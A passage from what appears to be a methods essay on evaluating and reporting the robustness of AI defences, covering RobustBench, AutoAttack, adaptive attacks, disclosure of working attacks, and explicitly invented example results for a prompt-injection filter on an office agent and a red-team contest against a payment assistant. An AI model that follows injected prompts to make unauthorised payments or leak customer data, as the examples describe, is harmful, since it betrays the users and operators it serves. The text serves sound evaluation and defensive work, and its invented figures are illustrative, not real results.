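Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences at the time failed a few. The list covers attacks on models, so it has no items on human attackers, confidence intervals or the arithmetic of the deployed program.

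Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took most of these choices away from the developer. Their public leaderboard for image classifiers fixes the datasets, norms and radii, for example an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They run AutoAttack on every submitted model themselves and mark models that used extra training data. A reader can therefore compare two entries in the same list directly, which the 2019 checklist alone can't ensure. However, the leaderboard shows only accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, and covers only a few kinds of change to an image.

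Official documents cover other parts of the problem. The second part of the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks concerns formal methods, so it is most useful for the rows on proofs. NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks and defences that gives evaluators a shared vocabulary for the threat model, but it isn't a reporting form. Luo and Han, for instance, use its 2025 edition to define a *direct* attack, in which the malicious prompt is written by the user rather than hidden in outside material.

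For language models, Ulurmak and Kurban say that the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance on assurance both create a need for evidence that outsiders can interpret. But in the sources they reviewed, they found no single protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently. They propose six things that every safety test should specify:

- which behaviour counts as harmful
- what access the attacker has
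- how many attempts the attacker gets and when the test stops
- how the judge treats partial answers and refusals
- how much the defence hinders honest users
- the exact model, instructions, settings and tools

All six are in the reporting table. Their list is a better starting point for language models than the 2019 checklist, although it doesn't cover sample size, cost or proofs.

### Standard attacks and adaptive ones

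A standard attack suite takes little effort to run, is repeatable and is the same for everyone. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers for almost all the models they tested, so it catches many poor evaluations without expert work. But a standard suite is reliable only on the kinds of defence it was built for. RobustBench therefore excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation while classifying. These rules would exclude the small network with rounded inputs, which seemed robust only because its gradients were useless, but they also exclude randomised smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness.

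Developers may also tune their defences to a well-known suite, deliberately or not. Croce and colleagues try to counter this by having AutoAttack flag results that may be unreliable and by giving the leaderboard a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in their paper, that figure was at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's, so adaptive attacks had barely reduced the measured accuracy further. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how hard anyone had tried to break those models with adaptive attacks.

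A developer who relies on a detector should also test it against attacks designed to avoid it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack, AutoAttack, is too strong because at 8/255 it changes images so noticeably that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would prevent most attacks in practice. This is a fair point about the threat from AutoAttack's own images, but a much weaker argument for relying on detectors, because AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid them. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked a detector with a method that did, and succeeded.

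Evaluators should report results from both a standard suite of attacks, where one exists, and adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider attacks that ignore the defence to be of "very limited utility", but that seems too harsh when a standard suite allows defences to be ranked, since adaptive attacks vary with the skill of the person who designs them. Any claim about security should quote the adaptive result. If the two results differ a lot, the standard result shouldn't be used to rank that defence either.

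### How much to publish

Other people can check an evaluation far more easily if they have the code, the model and the attacks. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the road-sign attacks they tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the defences they tested in 2018, which took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues counted roughly one paper that re-tests old defences for every ten that propose new ones, and missing files make re-tests rarer.

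Publishing a working attack can also help criminals. The danger is small for altered images that fool a research model, because no product depends on that model. It is greater for a prompt that makes a deployed agent send money, especially since the attacks selected from the 2025 competition often worked on models that the attackers had never seen.

Evaluators can use a principle from cryptography to decide what to withhold. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A password meets that test, but the design of a defence takes months to replace, so a developer shouldn't count on keeping it hidden. An evaluator can treat a private set of attacks much like a password, provided somebody can write new ones when the old ones leak.

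Outsiders can't check attacks that are kept private. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of test items, for comparisons over time, with new ones that stay hidden until the test is over. For a live product, an evaluator could publish the threat model, the budget, the scoring code and all the counts immediately, give the working attacks to the developer and an independent reviewer, and release them after the flaw is repaired. Some flaws can't be repaired, and attacks that exploit them may have to stay private. The evaluator should still publish the counts, because a success rate helps an attacker very little.

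### Three claims rewritten

The following claims and their numbers are invented. Each original is a sentence that a developer might put in an announcement, and each revision gives enough detail for a reader to compare the defence with another tested in the same way.

**A proof.** The original claim is "Our classifier is provably robust on 73% of images."

> On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network labels 8,200 correctly without an attack. For 6,000 of these, version 2.1 of our verifier proved that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 to each input value. It found counterexamples for 1,500 and reached its 1,000-second limit on the other 700. Certified accuracy is therefore 60%, and robust accuracy on these images is between 60% and 67%. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the product uses 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor.

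The 73% came from dividing the 6,000 certified images by the 8,200 that the network labelled correctly. Another developer who divided by all 10,000 images would have reported 60% for the same network.

**A simulation.** The original claim is "Our filter cuts prompt injection to 2%."

> We tested the filter on an office agent in 200 simulated tasks. A fixed set of attacks, with one attempt per task, succeeded in four tasks (2%). An automated attack that used knowledge of how the filter works succeeded in 40 tasks (20%) within ten queries and in 90 (45%, 95% interval 38% to 52%) within 100. The rate was still rising when we stopped. Without the filter, the same attack succeeded in 180 tasks (90%) within 100 queries. A program counted a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. The filter blocked 12 of 2,000 harmless documents (0.6%), and the agent completed 70% of its ordinary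 tasks, compared with 78% without the filter.

The filter still halves the attacker's success rate, which may be worth having, but a customer who expected 2% would be badly surprised.

**An experiment.** The original claim is "Five hundred hackers spent a month trying to break our payment assistant, and all of them failed."

> Five hundred people registered, 60 made at least one attempt, and eight worked for more than ten hours. Together they spent 340 hours and made 9,000 attempts on the version released on 3 March. They could see the assistant's replies but not its instructions or code. We offered $10,000 to the first person to trigger an unauthorised payment, but nobody did. We also gave them an undefended version, without saying which was which, and 41 of the 60 triggered a payment on it. Eleven attempts on the defended version revealed another customer's balance, which the prize rules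 did not count as a success.
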